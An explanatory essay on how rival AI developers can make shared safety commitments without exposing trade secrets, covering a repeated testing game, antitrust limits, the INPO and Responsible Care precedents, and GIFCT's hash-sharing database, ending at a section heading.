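# How competing AI companies agree on shared safety commitments while keeping their commercial secrets

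## Why rivals cooperate on safety, and what they cannot share

A collective safety commitment is a joint promise by competing companies to prevent a harm that their products could cause or make easier. The companies cooperate only on preventing that harm and still compete for customers, staff and money. Nuclear operators and chemical makers ran such programmes long before companies sold chatbots, and internet platforms later built their own against terrorist and child abuse material. AI companies have since promised to test models before release and to warn each other of attacks, and in 2026 some began to discuss slowing down together. A coalition is a group of competitors that makes such a commitment or runs a shared safety programme. In AI the members are often frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

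Lost sales, lawsuits and fines normally give a company reason to test its products carefully, even without an agreement with its rivals. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave several reasons to doubt that these pressures are enough in AI. Buyers cannot tell how safe a model is, and developers themselves measure it poorly. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Competition makes matters worse, because a developer that cuts its testing gets ahead, and everyone it overtakes then has a reason to cut testing too. They cautioned that a race to the bottom requires a real advantage from being first, and some research on other industries suggests that latecomers often do better. Drug companies also hurry to market without a general collapse in safety, most plausibly because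 regulation and liability have made unsafe products expensive for them.

### Three forms of commitment

Members of a safety coalition promise to exchange information about threats, adopt a common standard, or limit or delay their products. Each promise requires them to reveal information that is often commercially sensitive, meaning that a rival could use it to compete. Examples include prices, costs, release dates, training methods, customer data and detection techniques.

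Exchanging threat information is the form of safety cooperation that requires companies to reveal the least. In adversarial distillation, for example, someone queries a company's model at scale, against its terms, and trains another model on the answers. The evidence is scattered across many companies, so no single one sees the whole campaign. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites a list by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, of what companies could usefully tell each other: account identifiers, the networks behind the accounts, patterns of behaviour, and hashes of the prompts. A hash is a short digital fingerprint computed from a file or text, which lets two companies find a match without sharing the original. Companies have reasons to guard even this information. The accounts belong to customers, who expect privacy. A behaviour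 pattern shows how the company catches abusers, who can change tactics if they learn of it. A report of an attack may also reveal a weakness that a competitor could use to win sales.

Companies reveal almost nothing by agreeing to a common standard, such as a fixed set of tests before every release, but checking whether they comply can expose commercial secrets. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), a study of European law, examines proposals for AI companies to monitor one another's development. A rival with that access could learn a company's research plans, its product roadmaps and how its system works internally. Test results alone can show what an unreleased model can do. Developers protect much of this information as trade secrets, which lose their value, and usually their legal protection, once disclosed.

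An agreement to limit or delay products requires the most disclosure. To define the delay, members have to know what each of them is building and roughly when it would be ready. If they cap computing power, they also need to know how much each member uses. Hua and Belfield single out this information as especially sensitive because computing power is a main part of a developer's costs. Even an informal warning before a release gives a rival information about future products that it can use to adjust its own plans.

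*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven other kinds of cooperation, including shared computing power and jointly built test models, but those are joint projects more than promises about conduct. Of the three promises, the ones that could prevent the most harm tend to require the most disclosure.

### The testing game

This example shows why disclosure matters so much. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide before a release whether to test its model fully or skip the tests. The numbers are invented. The first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets.

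| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A skips** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B tests, A earns 8 by skipping and 6 by testing. If B skips, A earns 3 by skipping and 2 by testing. So A does better by skipping whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both skip and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 6 each by testing. Good faith does not help, because A does better by skipping even when it is certain that B will test.

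But developers release models repeatedly, and what one does today can affect how the other behaves next time. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A d of 0.8 means a payoff of 10 next round is worth 8 now. Suppose both developers start by testing. If one skips testing, the other finds out with probability p. If it does, both skip testing from then on.

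A developer that always tests earns 6 in every round, which is worth

6 + 6d + 6d² + … = 6/(1 − d).

Now let it skip once. It gains 8 − 6 = 2 immediately. With probability p the rival notices, and from the next round on the developer earns 3 per round instead of 6. Losing 3 in every later round costs 3d/(1 − d) in today's terms, so the expected loss is p × 3d/(1 − d). Testing is stable when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

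p × 3d/(1 − d) ≥ 2, which gives p ≥ 2(1 − d)/(3d).

The same condition applies to a developer that plans to skip in every round until someone catches it, because it makes the same comparison each time.

For d = 0.8, the threshold is 0.4/2.4, or about 0.17, so two developers who care a good deal about the future can sustain testing even if five out of six violations go unnoticed. For d = 0.5, it is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, so two out of three violations must be detected. Below d = 0.4, the threshold exceeds 1, so even perfect monitoring cannot sustain testing.

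Believing that the game will end soon lowers d. A developer that expects the next model to settle the race has little to lose from its rivals' anger. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that if AI progress is very rapid, responsible development looks more like a game played once than a repeated one, and the incentive to cooperate shrinks.

Secrecy lowers p, the chance that a skipped test is discovered. If d is again 0.8 and an outside auditor would catch one skipped test in four, the expected loss from skipping is 3 and the gain is 2, so the agreement holds. If the members instead decide that their test records are too sensitive for anyone to see, and only one skipped test in ten is discovered, the expected loss falls to 1.2 and a company gains by skipping. The companies are as sincere as before and the harm is just as bad, but the agreement fails because they kept their records secret.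 This is the main argument for an independent audit, in which an outside party checks whether a company does what it committed to do. The auditor reads the records, and the rivals learn only the verdict.

The model is crude. Companies can test more or less thoroughly, and Askell and colleagues note that a company can fall short through poor foresight without deciding to cheat. They also point out that when an agreement is vague, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, so the others do not know when to react. False alarms are also a problem, because in the version above a single mistaken accusation would end cooperation forever. Some forgiveness prevents that, but it also weakens the penalty for cheating, so the members then need a higher p.

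Free riding, which means benefiting from others' safety work or reputation without contributing, is easier to prevent in a pool of threat information than in safety testing. The benefits of careful testing, such as public confidence in AI or the absence of a disaster, reach every developer, including one that skipped the tests. The benefit of the pool is a stream of warnings, which the coalition can cut off at once for a company that sends nothing. The other members can see that a company has contributed nothing without inspecting its laboratories.

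I would not push the contrast too far.

A member can submit stale or trivial signals and keep the good ones, and nobody else can tell what it withheld. Excluding companies also carries a legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce US antitrust law, warns that an association may harm competition by withholding benefits from would-be members when its members have a significant market presence and outsiders find it hard to compete without those benefits. Courts struck down rules of estate agents' boards that kept some brokers out of a shared listing of homes for sale. A coalition of the largest AI companies presumably faces less legal risk if it excludes companies for contributing nothing than if it excludes small companies because they are competitors.

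### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues used a general version of the same table, with letters in place of numbers, to identify five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate.

One reason rivals cooperate on safety is high trust, meaning confidence that the others will do their part. A developer that publishes its test results or lets an auditor in gives its rivals grounds for that confidence. Companies also tend to respond in kind when a rival visibly shows trust or withdraws it.

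Shared upside is the value of everyone cooperating, the 6 in the example. If hospitals and banks buy more AI once every large developer tests its models, the 6 goes up. Shared downside is how bad things get when nobody cooperates, the 3. If one serious attack using an untested model would lead legislators to restrict the whole industry, the outcome when every developer skips testing is worth less than 3, and each developer has more to lose if cooperation breaks down.

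Low advantage means that the 8 a company gets by cheating alone is not much more than the 6 it gets by cooperating. Fines and liability reduce this advantage. A close race increases it, since a few weeks saved on testing may decide who leads. Low exposure means that a company that cooperates alone, and so gets the 2, does not lose much. A developer that spends an extra week on tests while its rival skips them loses only a week, but one that holds back a finished model for six months while its rival sells may lose its customers.

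With d = 0.8, the original threshold was 0.17. Raising the upside from 6 to 7 lowers it to about 0.06. Cutting the lone skipper's payoff from 8 to 7 instead lowers it to about 0.08, and reducing only the payoff for mutual skipping from 3 to 1 lowers it to 0.10. A coalition that cannot make its members more transparent can therefore still strengthen the agreement by making cheating less worthwhile.

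Exposure does not appear in the formula because a company deciding whether to break a working agreement is not worried about being the only one to keep it. It matters at the start, when nobody knows who will join. Suppose customers abandon an untested model whenever a tested one is on sale, so that the lone skipper gets 5 instead of 8. Even in a single round, testing is then the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test. If the lone tester's payoff rises from 2 to 2.5, that likelihood only has to be more than one third. A developer's decision now depends on how much it trusts its rival, which made no difference in the original table.

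### What antitrust law forbids

The table would describe a cartel if "test" were replaced with "keep the price high." Two sellers would both earn more at the high price, but each is tempted to undercut the other, and they keep to the agreement because they can see each other's prices. Askell and colleagues note that a price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it, though one that mostly benefits consumers. Antitrust law, called competition law outside the United States, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain competition, partly to stop companies from solving that problem. Enforcers are therefore wary of the same habits that make a safety agreement work.

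In the United States, the main antitrust provision on agreements between companies is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements, called per se violations, without weighing their benefits. The FTC lists price-fixing, dividing up markets and rigging bids as almost always illegal, and courts ordinarily treat agreements to limit output the same way. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

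Courts would probably judge much safety cooperation under the rule of reason and allow it. Felstead takes this view of testing each other's models, exchanging incident reports and building models jointly. Common standards also have some legal support, since the FTC accepts reasonable codes of ethics that protect the public, though it has acted against codes that stopped members from competing on price. For sharing threat information, cybersecurity provides a helpful precedent. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that antitrust law should not block legitimate exchanges about cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress protected them by statute. Just Security's article argues that the statute does not cover the newer risks from AI models.

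Agreements to delay are much harder to defend. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a coordinated pause takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop releasing products, so a court might condemn it per se. Even under the rule of reason, a safety justification may not save it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and other work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might see AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. But firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties, which would make a pause hold, are also the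 best evidence of an illegal agreement, Felstead notes. Written terms that raise p in the game could therefore be used against the members in court.

Companies can also break competition law without agreeing on anything. If rivals tell each other their future prices or product plans, each can adjust to the other and they compete less. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers such exchanges, and fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. According to Hua and Belfield, an exchange is risky under this law when the information is confidential and recent, concerns individual companies, and covers a large part of the market. The information needed to monitor safety has nearly all of these features, because old averages would not show whether a particular developer is cutting corners now.

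It is harder to say how much the law deters AI companies. Besides the FTC and the Department of Justice, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their damages, so a cautious lawyer may advise against cooperation that a court would allow. The two federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked the public what should replace them. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would exempt some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law. Just Security's article, written by people who had drafted an earlier proposal for such a law, calls antitrust fear a central reason why developers do not work together more, but concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may play a part. Outsiders can hardly tell these motives apart, because a company that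 would rather not share has an incentive to cite legal risk as the reason.

### The usual precautions

Trade associations have long faced this problem, and their routines are fairly standard. One is to keep certain subjects off the agenda. The National Law Review lists prices, sales territories, customers, individual members' choice of suppliers, marketing plans and new products as topics that are almost always off limits. Another is to have an antitrust lawyer at meetings. *FTC to Trade Associations*, a checklist from the law firm Arent Fox, tells companies to ask whether counsel will attend when sensitive matters may come up, and associations to ask whether people can slip into "off the record" discussions.

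The third routine is for each company to send its data to an independent party, which combines the figures and returns only totals or averages. The FTC regards aggregated data under independent management as less worrying than direct exchange, and historical data as less worrying than current or future data. Under earlier US guidance, according to a briefing on Mondaq, enforcers were unlikely to challenge an exchange of price or cost information if an independent party managed it, the data were at least three months old, at least five firms supplied them, no firm contributed more than 25 per cent, and the results were aggregated. The Department of Justice withdrew that guidance in February 2023 as too permissive.

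Passing secrets through a go-between does not make an exchange between competitors lawful. Hua and Belfield cite AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that helped run a cartel in organic peroxides. A European court upheld the finding that it had broken competition law, even though it did not sell the chemicals itself. The same reasoning applies to industry associations such as the Frontier Model Forum, through which several large AI developers exchange safety information. If an association hands out members' sensitive data, European law treats that as an exchange between the members.

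AI coalitions can use only some of these tools. A warning that a certain account is attacking models today would be useless if it were delayed three months or averaged with other warnings. But the coalition can limit the warning to identifying the attacker, and leave out anything about prices, customers in general or the next model. Hua and Belfield recommend that an outside body do the monitoring. If only a competitor has the skill to do it, they would limit the exchange to what the monitoring strictly requires and bind the recipient by contract to use the information for nothing else. For warnings before a release, they suggest that a standards body review the material against criteria fixed in advance, so that no developer has to ask a rival for permission.

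## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: two older programmes with measured results

American nuclear utilities set up an outside body to monitor them decades before anyone proposed one for AI. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year to inspect their plants. Chemical makers followed ten years later with a programme called Responsible Care, after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. INPO has a much better reputation than Responsible Care, but economists have been able to properly test only Responsible Care.

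### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO is a non-profit company funded by the utilities, whose chief executives make up its board. It has 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with one of its executives. An inspection team can therefore include people who run reactors for other utilities and know where to look for problems.

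Documents from the 1980s show how an INPO evaluation proceeds. Austin (1988), the chief operating officer of Philadelphia Electric, sent them to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), when the company's Peach Bottom plant was in trouble. Each evaluator takes an area such as operations or maintenance, watches people at work, and compares what they do with a written performance objective. Where the plant falls short, the evaluator writes a finding and a recommendation. INPO's president may send the chief executive extracts in advance, and the team then presents its results at an exit meeting with the chief executive. INPO also puts the plant in one of several overall categories. There were five at that time, and the lowest was called "marginal". A plant with a low rating got extra "progress check" visits, and its next full evaluation came early.

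The public does not see INPO's plant ratings, but at a closed annual meeting INPO's president showed them to the utilities' chief executives. An executive with a poorly rated plant had to sit among his peers while they looked at its rating.

Between visits, INPO collects data on equipment, power output and mishaps. All member stations now report the same figures, and each can compare itself with the rest of the industry. INPO assigns each station to one of four levels of monitoring. Just under 70 per cent are at the lightest level, and INPO wants 90 per cent there by 2030. After a serious event at one station, it sends the others a report with recommendations. Members share a great deal with each other about how they run their reactors, most of which they keep confidential from outsiders.

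Two outside parties see some of INPO's work. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, asked Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of cover, to have INPO send it every evaluation report on the company's reactors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a study of insurers as private regulators, reports that NEIL also requires INPO membership. The second party, the NRC, relies on INPO to accredit the utilities' training programmes and checks the process every year. Three of the five people who decide whether to renew each accreditation must come from outside the nuclear utilities. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, says INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

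### The pressure on Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and told the chief executive. It returned early, in December 1985, and put the plant in the bottom category. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were defensive at the exit meeting, so he sent another letter. In April 1986 he met the top two executives privately about a control rod error that resembled earlier ones at other plants. At its next evaluation, that October, INPO found some improvement and moved Peach Bottom up a category.

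Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on shift. The company then interviewed people who described video games, rubber band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep.

INPO then bypassed the executives. In August 1987, Pate told a board committee that management's basic approach had not changed and that improvements were unlikely to last. An industry advisory panel set up by INPO agreed. In September the plant fell back into the bottom category. The company at first refused to let INPO read its internal investigation, and agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

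Pate set out the whole history in a letter to the board on 11 January 1988. He blamed head office, and pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held accountable. INPO also asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. In his covering letter, Austin accepted that senior management was fully responsible and promised to bring in an outsider to run the nuclear business. Trout credits INPO with a part in the removal of the owner's top executives.

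The dates make this story less flattering to INPO. It had correctly identified the management problems more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings had not fixed them. Its rating of the plant was rising while the operators slept. The NRC learned about the sleeping from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the control room more professional. The engineers had tried to tell the company first. INPO's letter came nine months after the NRC had closed the plant, when the company was losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to restart.

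The broader evidence for INPO is mostly historical. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on well over a hundred interviews. He described appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and found that INPO did a great deal to change them. Camacho also cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's own lobby, NEI, gives INPO only part of the credit for two decades of improvement, alongside the utilities' safety culture and the NRC and its focus on the largest risks.

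### Responsible Care and the companies that joined it

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little about this by itself. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

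The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than a hundred management practices, but it set no performance levels. A member had to have a plan for reducing waste and could decide how much to reduce. Each member graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the codes.

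Chemical plants must report their toxic emissions to the government, and many chemical firms never joined. This made possible a comparison that INPO does not allow. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of a very dangerous substance could count as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one. Big plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and used the difference:

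relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions.

A positive number means a plant is dirtier than its peers. The study averaged these figures for each firm and tracked how they changed from year to year.

Firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry, were large, or had well-known names. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its pollution by nearly half over the period and improved faster once the programme had started, but the members improved no faster than they had before.

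This does not yet show that Responsible Care failed, because firms chose whether to join, which can produce what economists call a selection effect. If companies with serious pollution problems joined to get help or a better image, members would look bad even if the programme was helping them. Conversely, a useless programme would look effective if the companies that joined were already planning to clean up.

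King and Lenox tried to remove it by comparing each firm with itself over time. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But this test can estimate the programme's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The association had 130 participating firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that membership did harm, and more confident that it had not helped.

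Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, avoided depending on the switchers by using what economists call an instrument, something that pushes a company towards joining but has no other effect on the plant under study. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Suppose local regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining now takes Dow less extra work, because it has to do part of the work anyway. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Another instrument was whether a firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

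A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

That is a surprisingly large effect, and it depends on the instruments. If Dow responded to the pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, pollution there would rise whether or not Dow had joined the programme, and the method would wrongly attribute the increase to membership. If Dow instead installed the same new equipment at both plants, the method would make the programme look better than it was. The earlier version, which had a smaller sample, found no reduction on average, and under some assumptions it found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution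 per employee. None of these analyses found that membership cut pollution on average, but the size of the harm is much less certain.

Membership might lead a company to pollute more by reducing outside pressure on it. King and Lenox suggested that when every member gets the same badge, good and bad firms are hard to tell apart, so activists and regulators leave the bad ones alone. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found some evidence of this in workplace safety. Members received fewer planned government inspections than other firms, and possibly more lenient ones.

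Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership did reduce accidents, by about three a year per hundred plants, or 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members instead, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 per hundred plants, but that was still worth $180 million a year. Companies may have followed the programme's advice where it saved them money, since an explosion wrecks the owner's plant and stops production, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people.

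### What compulsory certification changed

The association had tried a check by industry peers in 1996, but it was not an audit and did not look for breaches of regulations. The programme also required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1998 a campaign group tested this by asking members' plants for the information, and only a quarter were willing and able to supply it. The association approved certification by independent third parties in 2002 and made it compulsory from 2005. Members had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew every three years.

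The later studies used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in members' results after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. This method removes any constant gap between the groups, so it does not matter that members started out dirtier. It can still mislead if the groups' results were already diverging, or if firms joined because of something else that was changing. The studies therefore also used instrumental variables and other corrections for the choice to join.

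Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no such effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. A 2013 draft of the emissions study had reported that members cut their pollution after certification, but the published version did not find this.

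These results don't show that independent audits are useless. Responsible Care's certifiers checked whether a company had the required management system, so a plant with high emissions could still pass. Members had also gone through some form of peer review since 1996, so the studies measure what outside certification added to peer review, not how it compares with no checking at all. Certification may also have had little room to reduce accidents. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), an earlier version of the accident study, found that after 1995 members no longer had significantly fewer accidents than other firms, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up.

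The association rejected the criticism. Its spokesman said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that self-regulation works when there is a clear and impartial check on compliance and when campaigners or the threat of regulation can discipline the members. Responsible Care acquired something like that check in 2005, but campaigners and the threat of regulation never did much to discipline its members.

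### Why INPO did better

One common explanation is that utilities did not compete. In the 1980s most were regional monopolies with state-regulated prices, so a utility in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Illinois how to maintain a pump. Chemical companies, by contrast, competed for the same customers. The lack of competition probably made INPO much easier to found, but it cannot be the whole reason INPO lasted, because the utilities remained members when many states opened their electricity markets to competition, starting in the late 1990s.

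Dozens of start-ups now want to build new kinds of reactor. They are a better test of the role of competition because they have investors to please and designs to protect. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit. INPO had to sign non-disclosure agreements with seven companies before it could talk to them. Commercial secrets have slowed INPO considerably, but it accepted TerraPower in July, as Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports.

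Shared reputation only partly explains the programmes' results, because companies in both industries had one to protect. An accident at any nuclear plant threatens every utility, which is why Rees chose the title *Hostages of Each Other*. Chemical makers were in the same position, and they had a programme because of Bhopal. The industries differed in how a company could protect the common reputation. A utility had to prevent meltdowns because it could not hide one. Few people notice a chemical plant's yearly emissions, and King and Lenox point out that a trade association can also try to change public opinion without reducing pollution.

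The Price-Anderson Act also gave utilities a lasting financial reason to care about badly run plants elsewhere. The act limits liability for nuclear accidents and requires every reactor owner to pay towards the damage after a major accident at any plant. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, thinks this explains INPO's success, since it made the utilities each other's insurers. That seems too strong, because the act dates from 1957 and the utilities founded INPO only after an accident had frightened them.

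The regulator and the insurer are the most convincing part of the explanation. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and Peach Bottom supports his view, because its managers ignored INPO for two years but had to obey the NRC's shutdown order. Chemical makers also had government regulators, but they sent their self-assessments only to their association, and they could leave the programme with little consequence. A utility that left INPO would risk losing its insurance, and Devanney thinks it could hardly run a plant. Because the insurer can withhold cover and the NRC can close a plant, INPO does not need to fine anyone, which avoids the antitrust risk of competitors penalising each other.

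In the previous section's testing game, certification raised the chance of detecting a company that fell short, but being caught still did the company very little harm. INPO had both inspectors to find shortfalls and a substantial penalty for them.

INPO's advice also paid for itself. Its executive Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so safer plants usually earn more. This fits the results in the chemical industry, where the programme seems to have reduced accidents for a time but not emissions.

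### How far this applies to AI developers

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, cite nuclear power and aviation as evidence that voluntary programmes can play an important role in AI. AI developers share some of the conditions that helped INPO. Very few companies develop frontier AI, fewer than the 27 members INPO has according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. They also share a reputation. Trout argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry, which gives each developer an interest in the others' behaviour.

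The comparison is weakest on competition. Trout himself describes an existential race for market share. RAND, in a report on AI security that draws on the nuclear and chemical industries, says competitive pressure raises questions about whether self-regulation is adequate. An AI developer cannot lend its engineers to inspect a rival as readily as a utility can, because they would see the rival's commercial secrets. In this respect, AI developers look more like the reactor start-ups than the utilities that founded INPO.

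AI also has no counterpart to the NRC, which keeps its own inspectors on site and can revoke a plant's licence. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues that a voluntary code for AI is only as good as its weakest member and lacks enforcement. It favours bodies such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates part of the financial industry through an industry-written code, supervised by a government agency. King and Lenox would prescribe something similar.

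Trout would supply the missing penalty through insurance. He proposes a law requiring the major developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks, ideally from a specialised mutual they own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want to know how they test their models. Reddy draws the same lesson from Price-Anderson. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea, but he also says such an insurer is unlikely to appear without government intervention. Critics of regulation by insurance point out that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. A mutual with no rivals would have less reason to underprice, but it would still have to judge risks with almost no record of past losses.

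Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether because nuclear weapons involve central control, clear physical limits and sudden, unmistakable disasters, none of which they think AI has. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on AI risk that relies on the comparison, cites this objection and replies that it is comparing AI with civilian power stations. That answers the point about weapons, but power stations also fail in ways that engineers understand and can measure. INPO's evaluators knew what a well-run control room looked like, whereas nobody has comparable experience of safely running a model more capable than any before it. Much of the harm from AI, such as fraud or bad advice, may also be spread out and hard to trace, more like a chemical plant's emissions than a meltdown.

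It is also unclear whether AI developers benefit financially from safety, as utilities do. Customers value a model that does not leak their data or break their software, and rivals could probably help each other with that, as the utilities did. Tests for whether a model could help someone build a weapon delay its release and do nothing for most buyers. If AI developers behave as the chemical makers did, a voluntary programme would do better at preventing data leaks and software failures than at testing for weapons risks.

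## The terrorist content database: matching files without exchanging them

Internet companies help each other keep terrorist material off their services while revealing far less than nuclear utilities do to the inspectors INPO sends into their plants. They exchange fingerprints of the files they have found, but don't share the files, the accounts that posted them or their detection software.

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. According to GIFCT's *Fighting Terror with Tech*, Islamist extremist terrorism was then on the rise, and terrorist material was spreading across many platforms on an unprecedented scale. A company could delete a video from its own site but not the copies on its rivals' sites. GIFCT has since become a separate non-profit, and GIFCT (2026) reported 44 member companies in November.

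The members compete for users and advertisers, but few advertisers want their ads shown beside an execution video. In terms of the testing game, a member gains little by cheating, so this is one of the easier harms for rivals to tackle together.

### From one company's file to another's decision

GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes the procedure. If a moderator at Dropbox finds an ISIS execution video, Dropbox computes a hash of it and checks the video against GIFCT's taxonomy, a shared list of the kinds of material that qualify for the database. Dropbox then uploads the hash with labels explaining why the video qualifies. The video stays at Dropbox, and the database receives no information about the user who posted it.

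Later someone uploads the same video to Vimeo. Vimeo computes a hash of the upload, compares it with the database and finds a match. A reviewer at Vimeo looks at the video and applies Vimeo's own rules, which may mean deleting it or leaving it up because it is part of a news report. Vimeo takes no automatic action when Dropbox adds a hash.

Members must sign an information-sharing agreement before they get access. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025 and lists 23 as using or connecting to the database.

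A rival learns very little from an entry. Nobody can easily turn a hash back into a picture, and according to GIFCT (2025), the hash carries no link to the platform the file came from. The arrangement probably also reduces antitrust risk, since members make no agreement to remove anything.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact hash changes completely if one bit of the file changes. It almost never matches the wrong file, but anyone can defeat it by re-saving a video at lower quality. A perceptual hash describes what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes.

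A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 16 squares and works out their average brightness. The hash has a 1 for every square that is brighter than average and a 0 for every other square. The method compares two pictures by counting the positions where their hashes differ. The hashes below are invented.

| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original propaganda image | 1100 1100 1100 0011 | 0 |
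| Copy with a logo in the corner | 1100 1100 1100 1011 | 1 |
| Tightly cropped copy | 1000 1101 1110 0110 | 5 |
| Unrelated holiday photo | 1100 1110 0100 0101 | 4 |

No threshold classifies every image correctly. A company that accepts up to three differing bits catches the copy with the logo but misses the cropped one. To catch the cropped copy, it has to accept up to five, and then it also flags the holiday photo.

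False matches rise quickly as the threshold loosens. Of the 65,536 possible 16-bit hashes, 17 are within one bit of the original and 6,885 are within five. If unrelated pictures had random hashes, a threshold of one bit would wrongly flag about 260 in every million, and a threshold of five would flag about 105,000.

Longer hashes make accidental matches much less likely. PDQ, an image hash that Facebook released in 2019, has 256 bits, and its designers suggested counting two images as a match if their hashes differ by no more than 31 bits. Two random hashes differ by about 128 bits, so they will almost never match. But real pictures vary less than random numbers, and two different screens of white text on black may still match.

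Even a perfect perceptual hash doesn't capture context. A still from an ISIS video has the same hash in a newspaper article as in a recruiter's post, so a person has to review the match.

### Agreeing on what counts as terrorism

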